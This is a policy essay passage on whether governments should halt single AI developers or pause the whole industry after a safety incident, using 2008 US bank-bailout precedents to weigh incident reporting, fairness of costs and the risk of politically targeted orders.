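If officials can halt one AI developer at a time, a developer that reports an accident risks its reputation and may also give officials the evidence they use to halt it. The AI Futures Project already thinks companies are unlikely to share details of safety incidents voluntarily, because doing so would hurt them competitively. The threat of a single-developer order gives them another reason not to. If developers behave like the banks, those with the worst problems will be the most reluctant to report them.

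The comparison is imperfect because borrowing from the discount window is voluntary, whereas Congress can require developers to report accidents and admit auditors. But auditors who rely on staff to explain what went wrong still need their cooperation. The design of the auctions suggests a partial remedy. If every developer had to file an incident report on the same day each month, filing one would not mark a company as troubled. Developers would still have to report urgent dangers at once. Congress could also make a prompt report count in a company's favor when officials decide how long a halt should last.

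Under an industry-wide pause, a company that reports its own accident loses sales but does not fall behind its competitors, so it has less reason to hide the accident. But its competitors would also have to stop, and they might press it to keep quiet.

The type of order may affect whether companies look for and report flaws in each other's models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that findings by Amazon's researchers led to the June order. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and is unlikely to have wanted the order, but a true competitor might want one. Single-developer orders give every company a reason to search its rivals' models for dangerous flaws, which is useful as long as somebody neutral checks the results. If the whole industry had to pause instead, a company that reported a rival's flaw would have to stop its own work too, so it might say nothing.

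Reporting can also bring blame. *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a commentary on the end of the June order, paraphrased Anthropic as saying that the government had overreacted and Amazon was largely at fault.

### Nine banks at once

On October 13, 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson met the heads of nine of the country's largest financial institutions and told them to take a combined $125 billion in government capital. A draft of his talking points included a warning for any reluctant executive that "your regulator will require it anyway". According to *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), a report by SIGTARP, the program's inspector general, officials treated the nine alike because Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke wanted to avoid marking any one of them as weak and starting a panic.

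The 2008 capital injections into nine large US banks are the best banking precedent for making sound companies share a measure that only some of them need. They worked in that no single bank stood out, but they also required officials to mislead the public. Paulson and Bernanke called all nine banks healthy, although Paulson feared at the time that one of them might fail. Within months, Citigroup and Bank of America each needed another $20 billion.

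Uniform terms were expensive too. Damon Silvers, a member of the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), complained that the Treasury had overpaid for its shares, largely because it priced the big banks as if they were equally sound. Research published by the Cato Institute found that 20 of the largest recipients, which took about 80% of the money, paid taxpayers a return of 11% a year, while comparable shares in the market returned 39%.

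Naming a weak bank makes it weaker, because customers withdraw their money. This reason for secrecy barely applies to AI, since customers do not make a dangerous model more dangerous by leaving. Publishing the details of a flaw could help attackers, but officials can name the company and keep the technique secret. Officials therefore have no good reason to conceal whose accident caused an AI pause, and other developers need to know what to look for.

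### Paying for someone else's accident

An industry-wide pause spreads the cost in a way that many people would find unfair. Suppose company A has an accident, and a three-month halt would cost any developer $2 billion in sales of new products. If officials halt only A, it also loses $3 billion of business to companies B and C, so A is $5 billion worse off and its rivals are together $3 billion better off. If officials pause the whole industry, A, B and C each lose $2 billion, even though only A had an accident.

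If officials pause all three companies, customers gain nothing by switching, and each company loses $2 billion. A still has a reason to avoid accidents, but a weaker one, and it bears only a third of the total loss. B and C bear the rest, however careful they were. Officials could make A lose more than B and C by letting those two restart first or by making A compensate them.

That compensation would be fair only if the danger came from A. If all three had built models with the same flaw and A's happened to fail first, A was mostly unlucky, and halting A alone would reward B and C for their luck.

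A pause on new releases also preserves the existing ranking of developers. Fable 5's lead lasted about a month. If the government had paused all new releases for six months the day after Fable 5 came out, while leaving existing models on sale, the lead would have lasted about seven months. Customers would have faced higher prices or worse products. A newcomer with a better model ready would have suffered most, because it would have had no older model to sell while it waited.

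A pause would help small companies below the threshold, since they could keep improving while the leaders had to stop. Companies just above the threshold would face the same restrictions as the largest ones with far less money to wait them out, so they could lose ground to both the largest companies and the smallest.

### Can officials aim a uniform rule at one company?

The strongest reason to accept these losses is that an order against one developer can look like political punishment. Three days after the June order, *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raised the question that many critics asked. The suspicion does harm even if it is wrong, because developers that believe it will conclude that flattering officials protects them better than safety work does.

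The AI Futures Project argues that a government has "no way" to use a limit on computing power against a company it dislikes, because the limit applies to every frontier company equally. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a violation. But investigators could catch this more easily than a biased judgment about risk, because whether the company used its chips for something forbidden is a question of fact.

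I think the argument is right about the comparison but wrong about "no way". The same rule can affect companies very differently. The group's suggested minimum of 70% of computing power for outside customers would barely affect a company that already met it, but a company that devoted 40% to them would have to rearrange its whole business. An official who knew how each company used its chips could pick a percentage that hurt one and spared the other. Officials also choose the starting date, and a pause that begins the week before a company's launch hurts that company most.

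Exceptions create more room for favoritism. The group would let safety researchers ask auditors, case by case, for permission to publish less of their work. That seems sensible, but some auditors could be more lenient than others, letting one company keep secrets that another would have to reveal.

TARP shows that officials can apply even a single set of published standards unevenly. SIGTARP's *The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2015) found that the Treasury let some of the largest banks leave without meeting the government's criteria, after they pressed to escape the stigma of staying. Smaller banks had to meet stricter standards. Leaving early was valuable if Berger and Roman are right that early repayment produced most of the competitive advantage. Their early repayers included many banks besides the largest, so SIGTARP's finding explains only part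 of that advantage.

Even so, targeting one company with a uniform rule takes more effort than sending it a letter. The official has to find a number that hurts the target, defend it in public, and accept that it will also hurt friendly companies in a similar position. Those companies will object, and they have money and lobbyists. Congress could make the abuse harder still by requiring officials to estimate what a pause would cost each developer and publish the estimates before it starts. That would make it easy to spot a rule that cost one company billions and the others almost nothing.
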